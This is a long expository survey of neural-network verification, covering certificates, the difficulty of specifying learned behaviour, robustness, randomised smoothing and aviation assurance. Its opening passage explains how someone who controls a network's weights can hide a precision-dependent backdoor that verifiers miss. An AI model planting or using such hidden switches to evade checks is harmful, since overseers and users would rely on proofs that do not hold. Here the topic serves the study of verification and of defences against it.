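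An attacker can use rounding differences to hide behaviour from a verifier. Suppose a network computes d = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and adds 1000·(1 − d) to one of its outputs. With real numbers, d is 1, so the extra term is zero for every input. A verifier that works in double precision also computes zero. On a device that uses single precision, d is 0, and the output rises by 1,000. Szász and colleagues built networks with similar hidden behaviour, which depended on the precision or the order of operations in the deployment environment. None of the verifiers they tested detected it.

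This attack requires control over the network's weights, so it matters most to people verifying networks obtained from somebody else. With an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually small, and they change the answer only when the output is already close to the limit. An engineer can allow for this by proving a stricter property, with a margin larger than any error the machine could introduce. Working out that margin requires knowing the machine's precision and the orders in which it may add numbers. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic can bound the machine's result if the verifier knows which order of addition gives the most extreme value, but this is seldom known for a graphics processor. Jia and Rinard instead suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point rounding by using a small set of whole-number values.

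The competition's organisers faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run each counterexample on a fixed version of a standard program, and only an exact violation can overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because a borderline case could still give a different result on another machine.

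### Verifiers that produce proofs

Some researchers have tried to remove the need to trust the verifier by having it output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The certificate is a counterexample if the property is false, and a proof that no counterexample exists if it is true. Bounding and splitting give this proof a natural structure.

In the example with y ≤ 1, the proof has two branches. In the branch where x1 ≥ x2, the output is x1 − x2. A counterexample there would have to satisfy three inequalities:

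    x1 ≤ 1
    −x2 ≤ 0
    x2 − x1 < −1      (the output exceeds 1)

Adding them cancels both variables and leaves 0 < 0, which is impossible, so the branch contains no counterexample. In larger problems the verifier may have to multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers before adding them. Those multipliers are the certificate, called a Farkas certificate after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. Finding them can take a long search, but a program can check them exactly just by multiplying and adding fractions.

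Gokavarapu shows how to combine such certificates into a proof about the whole set of inputs. The proof is a tree that records every split, with a certificate at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches together cover all the inputs and that each certificate ends in a contradiction. The verifier can use fast floating-point arithmetic, and even contain bugs, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. HOL Light also separates finding a proof from checking it.

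These proofs can be very large. Reluplex made more than 1.5 million splits while proving the first ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, and each remaining branch would need its own certificate. Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017, and Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing them in 2022. The competition still doesn't require them, though Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term aim.

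Such a certificate protects against errors in the verifier, including rounding errors. But its inequalities describe a network that computes with real numbers, so a hidden switch like the one above would still pass the check. To exclude the switch, the inequalities would have to describe the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

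## Why learned behaviour resists a complete specification, from 2016

Better verifiers and checkable certificates strengthen the evidence that a network meets its specification, but somebody still has to write the specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), first published in July 2016 and revised the next year, explains why this is so hard for learned components. It starts from the three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove.

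To verify AMD's divider, people could supply a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry list five challenges in verifying AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, making the computations fast enough, and designing systems that are correct from the start. A faster solver helps with the computations but cannot supply a missing specification.

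Their example is the part of a self-driving car that tells people apart from other objects. They ask what its specification could be and what language it could be written in. They argue that such a component is hard to specify, and that specifying it may be impossible if its task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds when human judges cannot tell it from a person. They suggest specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves.

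### What people can specify

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Seshia, Desai and colleagues at Berkeley, collected the properties that researchers had managed to write down. The table shows some of the main classes, where f(x) is the network's output for the input x and the arrow means "implies".

| Property | Requirement | What exposes a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation | P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)), for every x | One input |
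| Local robustness at a labelled input x | size of δ < β ⇒ f(x + δ) is the label of x | One input |
| Global robustness | distance from x1 to x2 < β ⇒ f(x1) ≈ f(x2), for every pair | Two inputs |
| Semantic invariance | x1 and x2 differ only in ways that should not matter ⇒ f(x1) = f(x2) | Two inputs |
| Monotonicity | x1 ranks no higher than x2 ⇒ f(x1) ranks no higher than f(x2) | Two inputs |
| Demographic parity, a kind of fairness | The probability of each output is the same for every value of a sensitive attribute | A population of inputs |
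| System-level safety | At all times, car moving ⇒ distance to objects > Δ | One run of the whole car |

Most work in formal methods deals with trace properties, which a single run of the system can violate. Global robustness, semantic invariance, monotonicity and demographic parity are hyperproperties, so a violation shows up only when someone compares runs. For instance, a bank's network might reject one loan applicant and accept another who earns less but is otherwise alike. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, but together they violate monotonicity. A verifier can check such pairs by treating two copies of the network as one larger network.

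These four properties compare a network's outputs with each other, so people can state them without knowing which output is correct, even for tasks they cannot define. This also makes the properties weak. A stop-sign detector that outputs "no" for every image satisfies all four. Local robustness excludes this detector, but only near images that a person has already labelled as stop signs.

Verifiers share a formal language, VNN-LIB, for stating properties. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), methods that train networks to have a property have no such shared language. Even with one, engineers would still have to decide which properties to specify.

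### If someone could define a stop sign

Some researchers think people use machine learning because they lack a formal specification. Leucker, in *Formal verification of neural networks?* (2020), attributes the popularity of machine learning to this absence and concludes that traditional verification does not suit it. Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), give the example of a network that drives a car and has to slow down when a stop sign appears. Anyone who could specify a stop sign in terms of pixels could program that specification as a detector and would not need to train a network.

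The argument has four steps:

1. A complete specification of the detector is a condition D that is true of exactly those images that show a stop sign.
2. If D is precise enough for a verifier, a computer can evaluate it.
3. A program that evaluates D is a correct detector.
4. Whoever has D therefore has no need for the network.

Engineers have proposed turning this reasoning into a rule. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component fully and then check it against its specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a training set cannot replace the specification because it covers only some of the possible inputs. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, propose adding a requirement to the standard: if engineers can completely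 specify a safety requirement, they must program it rather than use learning. Under this rule, engineers could use a network to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres, but they would have to program the detection of all obstacles within that distance, which radar, laser scanners and ordinary signal processing can handle.

The argument works well for stop signs but fails for some other tasks because step 4 doesn't account for limits on computing resources. The designers of ACAS Xu already had their table of advice and trained networks only to save memory.

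Step 3 works only because the detector's output is yes or no. A procedure that can check a yes-or-no answer can also produce the correct one. Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort lists, a task with a short and complete specification: the output must be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. This specification lets a computer check a sorted list but doesn't provide a practical way to produce one.

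Step 2 also has an exception. If someone had an exact mathematical model of every possible street and of how the camera turns a street into an image, they could precisely define a stop-sign image as any image the camera would produce from a street containing a stop sign. But evaluating that definition directly would mean searching through all possible streets, so a fast network would still be useful.

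Leucker's explanation therefore fits perception better than it fits machine learning in general. Even for perception, it counts only against a complete specification over pixels. It does not exclude conditions that settle some cases, or specifications of what the system does in the world.

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two conditions of the kind that settle some cases. Let F be the correct classifier and C a condition on its input x:

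    C is sufficient:  C(x) is true  ⇒  F(x) = yes
    C is necessary:   F(x) = yes    ⇒  C(x) is true

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the right way. It misses a person in a wheelchair. Their necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet tall, which rules out lorries but not dustbins. A programmed rule could answer "yes" when an object meets the sufficient condition and "no" when it fails the necessary one. The network would then decide only the remaining cases, which include the wheelchair user and the dustbin.

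The sufficient condition is easy to write in logic, with symbols such as Leg(l), Torso(t) and Connected(…). But a leg is no easier to define in terms of pixels than a pedestrian is. The formula is exact, but it defines one undefined concept through several others, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The height rule is easier to apply because a laser scanner can measure height.

Specifications of consequences don't refer to pixels. The minimum-distance rule for the car sets a distance in metres from every object, whether or not it is a pedestrian. This is stricter than pedestrian safety requires, but it protects pedestrians because a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every person. Salay and Czarnecki describe a case where this substitution fails. If the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which of them is a person.

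### Five reasons why axioms are missing

Axiomatising a requirement means stating it as explicit formal rules from which every case can be decided by deduction. Attempts to do this fail for at least five reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody can define the relevant inputs in terms of sensor values. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, and no one knows how to specify which of the 256^1,800,000 possible images show a pedestrian. Even the choice of word is uncertain. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of engineers replacing "pedestrian" with "person" because "person" is closer to what they meant. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules can only partly define such human categories, and that people also need examples. A different sensor can sometimes avoid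 the problem, as the laser scanner does for obstacles.

In other tasks, correctness depends on human judgement. The inputs and outputs of a program that summarises articles are easy to define, because both are strings of characters. But readers decide whether a summary keeps what matters, and no one can check this by observation, as they could check whether a pedestrian is in the road. A formal definition of a good summary would therefore have to predict what readers would think of it.

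An unknown environment is a problem even when engineers can state the requirement exactly. They usually deal with uncertainty by using a model that permits more behaviour than can really occur, so that a proof about the model also covers reality. Such a model is useless on a busy road, because if the other drivers can do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and every controller fails. A narrower model excludes some behaviour that may still happen. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables in rush-hour city traffic. They propose that the system work out which assumptions its safety depends on and monitor them while it runs.

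When people disagree about values, there may be too many axioms to choose from. Xie and colleagues define fairness as giving the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as race. Suppose a bank's network approves everyone who earns more than £40,000, and 60% of one ethnic group and 30% of another earn that much. The network satisfies this definition because it ignores ethnicity, but it violates demographic parity because it approves the groups at different rates. The bank could restore parity by lowering the threshold for the second group, but then two applicants who differ only in ethnicity could get different decisions.

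Seshia and colleagues describe another definition, counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group. If discrimination affects pay, the applicant's income might also have been different, so the bank would need a causal theory of earnings. A verifier could work with any of these definitions once someone had filled in the details, but choosing between them is a moral and political decision.

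Finally, some requirements hold only statistically. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. No single detection or miss can show whether it meets this requirement. Stating the requirement formally takes a definition of a miss and a probability distribution over everything the car might encounter. Salay and colleagues add that developers only have an estimate of the error rate, with a statistical guarantee of its reliability. Even a perfect estimate would be a long-run average, and a particular car could do worse over the limited distance it drives.

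### The logic of partial specifications

A partial specification can still rule out some unsafe behaviour. Let A be a set of axioms, and suppose that a verifier has proved that a system satisfies them. What the proof establishes depends on how A relates to safe behaviour:

Suppose we prove that a learned component satisfies a specification A. If every safe behaviour satisfies A, the proof rules out some unsafe behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. If every behaviour that satisfies A is safe, the system is safe, but A may forbid other safe behaviour. If neither is true, the system may still be unsafe, and A may forbid the right action.

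The third ACAS Xu property, which requires some warning about an intruder close ahead, belongs to the first case if every safe system would give one. The rule that a car must detect all obstacles belongs to the second case, at least when the only purpose is to avoid hitting people, because the rule may make the car brake for an empty cardboard box.

The third case can easily arise by accident. In 2017 Salay and colleagues suggested using a height limit of 9 feet to filter out false reports of pedestrians, and a year later Salay and Czarnecki set it at 8 feet. Either limit is sensible for almost everyone on a street, but a filter that discards taller objects would also discard a stilt walker in a parade. A proof that the filter works exactly as specified would guarantee that it makes this mistake. The filter also wouldn't correct a detector that misses children. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge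 that their conditions hold only with high likelihood.

Global robustness requires a yes-or-no detector to give the same answer for any two images that differ by less than β. If this requirement covers all possible images, only a detector that gives every image the same answer can satisfy it. For example, a photograph with a stop sign can be faded into one without through a series of images, each less than β from the one before. The detector has to give the same answer at every step, so it has to give both photographs the same answer. Researchers therefore have to limit the requirement to certain inputs or allow some changes in the output.

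To find out which case applies, someone has to compare the axioms with safety itself, which has no formal definition here. People therefore have to validate the axioms by judgement, testing and experience of accidents. Adding a correct necessary condition can help and does no harm, but no proof can show that the list is complete. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* similarly states that engineers usually find it difficult to write a complete specification and to show that it is complete, and that machine learning makes both harder.

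Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can and cover the rest with requirements for the data. They call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input. Safety often doesn't require a complete specification. If braking and steering round an obstacle are both safe, a specification can allow either and still cover everything that matters for safety.

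### Rice's theorem

Limits on what computers can prove are a separate matter, although people sometimes cite them as a reason why nobody can verify AI. The best-known limit is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

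Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs "stop". For any program M, we could build a new program that runs M, hides M's output, and then outputs "stop". The new program outputs "stop" if and only if M finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It still allows a proof about a particular program (such as the seL4 kernel), a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and a complete method for a narrower class of programs. An ordinary feedforward network, for example, passes values from layer to layer without loops, so it performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes. If its inputs are floating-point numbers from a bounded range, there are finitely many of them, and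 a computer could in principle test them all.

A network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many possible inputs, but if it uses ReLUs and the conditions are linear, splitting the ReLUs into cases will eventually settle whether it satisfies them. The problem's NP-completeness limits only how quickly this can be done.

The theorem does apply if a network can run in a loop with unlimited memory, because such a system can simulate any program. Even then, it covers only properties that someone has already stated exactly, so it doesn't explain why nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian.

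### A claimed conflict between safety and general intelligence

A more recent result sounds as if it rules out safe AI altogether. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define the terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
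- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its task is to decide whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they stop on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that consults A about itself:

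    program G:
        if A(G) = "well-behaved", loop forever
        otherwise, stop

If A answers "well-behaved", G loops forever and the answer is false, so a safe system cannot give that answer. But if A doesn't give it, G stops, so G is well-behaved. A person who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that G is well-behaved, while A can never give that answer. By the definition above, A is not an AGI.

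The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. A system counts as "safe" only if it makes no false claims, so a harmless mistake about a program would make it unsafe, while a truthful explanation of how to make a poison would not. The definition of AGI is extremely demanding, because failing on a single program built to defeat the system disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions might allow all three properties together.

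The comparison with people is also uneven, because the person solves G by assuming that A is safe, while G's behaviour depends on A's answer. A similar program could consult a particular person and do the opposite of what they predict, and that person could not answer correctly either. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that humans are strictly better reasoners. They also show that the theorem still applies if A is improved, because the improved system has its own version of G.

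Some of their other results apply to finite problems, which Rice's theorem does not cover. One concerns whether a path connects two points in a network. For any size T, they construct a case of that size that a safe, trusted, deterministic system cannot settle in much less than T steps, even though a person can settle it with a short proof. They also relax the definition of safety to let the system give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, there is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

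For verification, the theorem adds little to what Gödel and Turing already established. A sound verifier is "safe" in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, and its users already accept that it will sometimes answer "unknown". The theorem does not prevent a verifier from proving that a particular network meets a particular specification. Panigrahy and Sharan treat the difficulty of specifying safety for complex tasks as an additional problem.

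### Whether anyone will ever specify safety

People who worry about much more capable AI disagree about whether this additional problem has a solution. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three possibilities. Safety is formally specifiable if people will one day write down what it means in a form that software can check. It is informally specifiable if they can write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but never in such a form. It is nonspecifiable if they will never write it down.

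The post's author concedes that the boundary between the first two may depend on the tools available. A mathematically precise definition might be checkable in principle but take far too much work to check. The author tests the scheme on *Human Compatible*, a book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls for "provably beneficial" AI. Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. He also sketches the sort of theorem he hopes for, in which a machine built in a certain way would, with very high probability, do almost as much good for people as any machine with the same abilities could. The author objects that Russell's principles are far from mathematically precise and that the sketch leaves many of its conditions blank. The theorem also needs a measure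 of how good an outcome is for people, which depends on human judgement and contested values.

The three categories are more useful for classifying separate requirements than for classifying a whole system. A self-driving car should keep its distance from other objects, a requirement engineers can state formally. It should also drive considerately, which people can describe in words but may never agree on in detail. Calling the car's "safety" nonspecifiable would hide that engineers may be able to prove that the car meets the first requirement.

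A researcher who develops software-testing tools replied to the post, arguing that writing safety properties in code is worthwhile even if nobody ever proves them. He said that doing so forces people to clarify what they mean and lets a computer search for counterexamples.

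## Robustness and monotonicity as partial specifications, from 2017

Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, but people agree that a photograph of one still shows a stop sign after every pixel changes by an amount too small to see. A verifier can therefore try to prove that the network gives the same answer for the original photograph and any version changed this way, and a person has to label only the original.

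Networks don't meet this requirement automatically. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answers after alterations that people cannot see. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that training data alone cannot teach a network to resist such changes, because the requirement covers every image near a training image and the data contains almost none of these. Developers must state the requirement separately and then either train for it or verify it.

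### Local robustness

Take a classifier f, an image x with the label y, and a radius ε. Local robustness requires that

    f(x′) = y   for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote distance. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any one colour value, so ε = 2/255 lets every value move by up to two of its 255 steps. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers call the set of images within ε of x a ball, although under the maximum norm it is shaped like a box. If the network outputs a number instead of a class, that number must change by at most a chosen amount δ.

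The formula describes correct behaviour only if y is the right label for x and for every other image in the ball. If a person labelled x incorrectly, a proof shows only that the network repeats that mistake throughout the ball. A verifier checks neither assumption, because both concern what the images show.

A separate problem is deciding which inputs a specification should cover. Most possible grids of pixels look like static and will never occur in use, so there is no reason to require any particular answer for them. Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that do occur, which researchers call the data manifold, but in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of it. The usual substitute is a set of small balls around the examples in a data set. If one example is a photograph of a sign, a new photograph of that sign taken two steps to the left would normally lie outside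 all of the balls.

The traffic-sign problems that Ladner and colleagues describe from the 2026 verification competition show how small this coverage can be. Two researchers in Timișoara trained three networks on German road signs, then picked three test images for each network and five radii for the balls around each image, which gave 45 properties. The most accurate network recognised 96% of the German test signs. On sign types shared with Germany, it recognised 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, a drop that nobody could have inferred from proofs about balls around three German images.

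### Certified training

Networks trained in the ordinary way usually violate local robustness, and when they do satisfy it, verifiers often fail to prove it. One remedy is adversarial training, which searches the ball around each training image for an image that the network gets wrong, then trains the network on that image. This makes attacks harder, but the search may miss the worst image in the ball, so it does not prove that the network is robust.

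Certified training, which Eric Wong and Zico Kolter introduced in one form in 2017, replaces the search with bounds. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic:

1. Replace each training image with the box of all images within ε of it.
2. Pass the box through the network to get a range for each class's score.
3. Assume the worst, with the right class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top.
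4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on these worst-case scores.

Suppose the bounds for one box put the "stop sign" score between 2.0 and 3.1 and the "no sign" score between 0.5 and 2.4. These bounds do not prove robustness, because they allow "stop sign" to score 2.0 while "no sign" scores 2.4, even if no input in the box produces both scores. Training pushes the two ranges apart. Once the lower bound for "stop sign" is above the upper bound for "no sign", the calculation that guided the training also certifies the network for that image.

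Training on bounds penalises a network for the looseness of interval arithmetic as well as for real mistakes, so it favours networks that are easy to bound over networks that fit the data closely. Newer methods therefore train mostly on adversarial images, give the interval bounds a small weight, and leave the final proof to a branch-and-bound verifier. The team behind α,β-CROWN trained one of the competition's two small transformers this way, with a weight of 0.01 on the bounds.

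Researchers measure the result as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness. One standard test set, CIFAR-10, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported an ordinary accuracy of about 80% and a certified accuracy of about 63% on it at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255 the figures were about 53% and 35%. Networks trained only for ordinary accuracy classify more than 95% of the same images correctly, so training for the guarantee at the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

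Competition results are not comparable with these percentages. For the transformers, the proposers removed every test image on which an attack succeeded and every image that a basic bounding method could verify, then randomly chose 100 of the remaining images for each network. A tool's success rate on those images measures how well the tool performs on them, but it is little evidence of how often the network is robust.

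### Randomised smoothing

Bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so certified training works poorly on large images. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a tight guarantee for randomised smoothing, a method that does not analyse the network's internals. It turns an existing classifier f into a classifier g. To classify an image, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer.

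Let A be the most common class for the image x, with probability pA, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the answer A for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

    R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

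The formula comes from the worst-case classifier f. When x moves by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and if r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the move does the most harm when f's regions for A and for the runner-up have flat boundaries at right angles to the move. For this f, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both reach exactly one half when r = R. At any shorter distance A is still ahead, and since no other classifier does worse, the guarantee holds for every f, however large.

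A radius of 1.16 is visually small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the ball includes changing one value from 0 to 1, which moves the image by a distance of 1, but not turning one pixel from black to white, which changes three values and moves the image by √3, about 1.73. A typical larger image has 150,528 values, and spreading the permitted change evenly over them allows 0.003 per value, less than one brightness step.

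The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and his co-authors ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, whereas a branch-and-bound proof has no such chance of error. Even if f classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the lower bound is only about 0.99993, which limits R to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. The certificate applies to g, not f, and classifying a single image with g requires running f many times.

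In return, the method works on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified figure to 71%, with an ordinary accuracy of about 83%, by using an image-generating network to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classification.

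### Monotonicity, fairness and rate of change

Local robustness covers only the surroundings of labelled examples. Some other relations can cover every input and need no labels at all.

For some tasks, monotonicity is certain to be a correct requirement because it follows from the meaning of the task. The 2026 competition includes networks that estimate how many records in a database match a query. Widening a query cannot reduce the number of matches, whatever the database contains, so the estimate for the wider query should be at least as large. One can state this requirement without knowing the right count for either query.

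Engineers can also build monotonicity into a network. If every weight is zero or positive, raising an input cannot lower any sum in the first layer. ReLUs and later layers preserve that order, so the output cannot fall. This proof is short and needs no solver, but a ReLU network with no negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. Designers who need such a curve have to choose different node functions or train without the weight restriction and verify monotonicity afterwards.

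Individual fairness requires a network to treat similar people similarly. Seshia and colleagues observe that it resembles robustness, with a different notion of similarity. One way to write it is

    D(f(x1), f(x2)) ≤ d(x1, x2)   for every pair of applicants x1, x2

where D measures the difference between two decisions and d measures the difference between two applicants. A lender must therefore decide whether, say, two years away from work to raise a child makes one applicant different from another.

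A limit on the rate of change, called a Lipschitz bound, has almost the same form:

    ‖f(x1) − f(x2)‖ ≤ L · ‖x1 − x2‖   for every pair x1, x2

Unlike global robustness, a Lipschitz bound allows the answer to change as a photograph of a stop sign fades into one of an empty road, because it only limits how quickly the scores change. Suppose "stop sign" leads "no sign" by 3 points for some image, and the lead can change by at most 2 points per unit of distance. The answer then cannot change within a distance of 1.5. This distance is the radius of the image's certified ball, which is smaller for images near the decision boundary than for images with a clear winner.

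A network's L is at most the product of its layers' corresponding limits, and a computer can calculate that product quickly. The product is usually far larger than the true rate of change, so it gives tiny radii unless the designers constrain each layer during training.

### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, published a joint report called ForMuLA, short for Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance. Its case study is a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The network takes measurements from several sensors over a window of time and outputs its estimate as a single number, which ground staff use to help plan maintenance.

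Running a bearing until it fails reveals its true remaining life, but no known formula gives this value from the sensor readings, so the engineers could not write an equation like AMD's. They instead formalised how the estimate should vary. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call stability and monotonicity "non-functional requirements", meaning that they constrain the estimator's behaviour without specifying the correct estimate.

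Collins also supplied networks of this kind to the verification competition, together with three types of property:

- For robustness, the estimate must stay close to its original value when between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%.
- For monotonicity, the estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- An "if-then" property gives ranges for the inputs and requires the estimate to lie in an expected range.

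The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, so each covers only inputs near one recorded input. An estimator that always output 500 hours could satisfy both. The if-then properties can exclude such an estimator, but they require an expected range, which engineers can judge only for some combinations of readings.

Collins cared about global requirements. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each global property with a set of local properties around the test data points. They then combined a bounding method with simulations that search for violations. When the bounds are too loose and the search finds nothing, the property remains undecided. They left to future work any mathematical limit on how much the local properties could miss. Without one, the proofs hold only around the test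 points, and extending them to the inputs in between is extrapolation.

"Global" also needs careful reading elsewhere in this literature. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses it, in the context of a turbine's remaining life, to mean the surroundings of 100 consecutive points in a recorded series.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties that ForMuLA verified formally. The project assessed data quality with statistical methods, since no theorem about the network can show that the recorded bearings resemble those in service. Apart from the if-then ranges, the formal properties do not cover the accuracy of the estimates, so engineers still have to measure accuracy on bearings with known lifetimes. EASA considered the demonstration successful for this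 estimator but noted that formal tools need further development to handle larger models.

### What aviation authorities accept as evidence

Collins and EASA took an interest in such proofs because the usual evidence for aircraft software does not work for networks. Developers normally show that their tests exercise all the code and that each part traces to a requirement. Cofer argues that neither is meaningful for a network, because a few inputs can easily exercise every node without revealing unintended behaviour, and no individual weight or node corresponds to a requirement.

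EASA sets out alternatives in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), applicants must give measurable limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data, verify the model against a formal specification, and show that it is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain. That domain is the full range of conditions the system is meant to handle, including rare ones.

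EASA lets applicants choose their tools and accepts formal methods as one option. It states that ForMuLA identified some of these methods as "efficient means of compliance" with the concept paper's objectives, and Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) read the guidance as advocating their use both during training and when verifying the finished model. A proof like those for the bearing estimator can therefore count as evidence of stability. It would not meet the objective alone, because it covers only balls around test points rather than the whole domain.

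The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. EASA had a third issue out for comment by June 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. EASA also launched a separate research project on approving machine learning, which it says is meant to support its formal rulemaking.

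Verification researchers use "local robustness" for what aviation calls "stability", which concerns small changes around training data. In Cofer's account, "robustness" instead concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

Cofer thinks that networks could soon take on even the most critical functions, provided they have only a few numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values. Developers could use formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing to argue that such networks have no unintended behaviour. He cites a Boeing collision-avoidance network that he and two colleagues analysed with a network verifier. They found that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. He concluded in 2023 that developers could not yet meet the objectives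 for networks that process images.

### Certified balls that contain another class

Every use of local robustness as a safety requirement assumes that all images within a given distance of an original image should have the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption failed for some of the best certified networks of the time. They altered images within the radius at which a network was provably robust, and human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class. The network misclassified these images because it kept its original label, as the proof guaranteed.

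For example, darkening a few pixels can close the top of an open handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. If four pixels in a greyscale image change from white to black, the Euclidean distance is 2. A network certified at a radius of 2 around the original must still classify the altered image as a 4, so the certificate proves that the network makes a mistake.

For large radii, the axioms contradict each other. Under the maximum norm, a uniform grey image in which every colour value is 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. At a radius of 0.5, it therefore lies in the ball around each stop sign and in the ball around each empty road, but no classifier can give it both labels. The same problem can occur at smaller radii. If two images with different correct labels are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them lies within d/2 of both, so at a radius of d/2 at least one of the two robustness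 requirements is false.

Developers can reject a radius if it is at least the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled images in their data. They cannot approve a smaller radius this way, because the data may leave out images that people would label differently. For example, it may contain an open-topped 4 but no similar image that people would read as a 9, even though one would be easy to draw.

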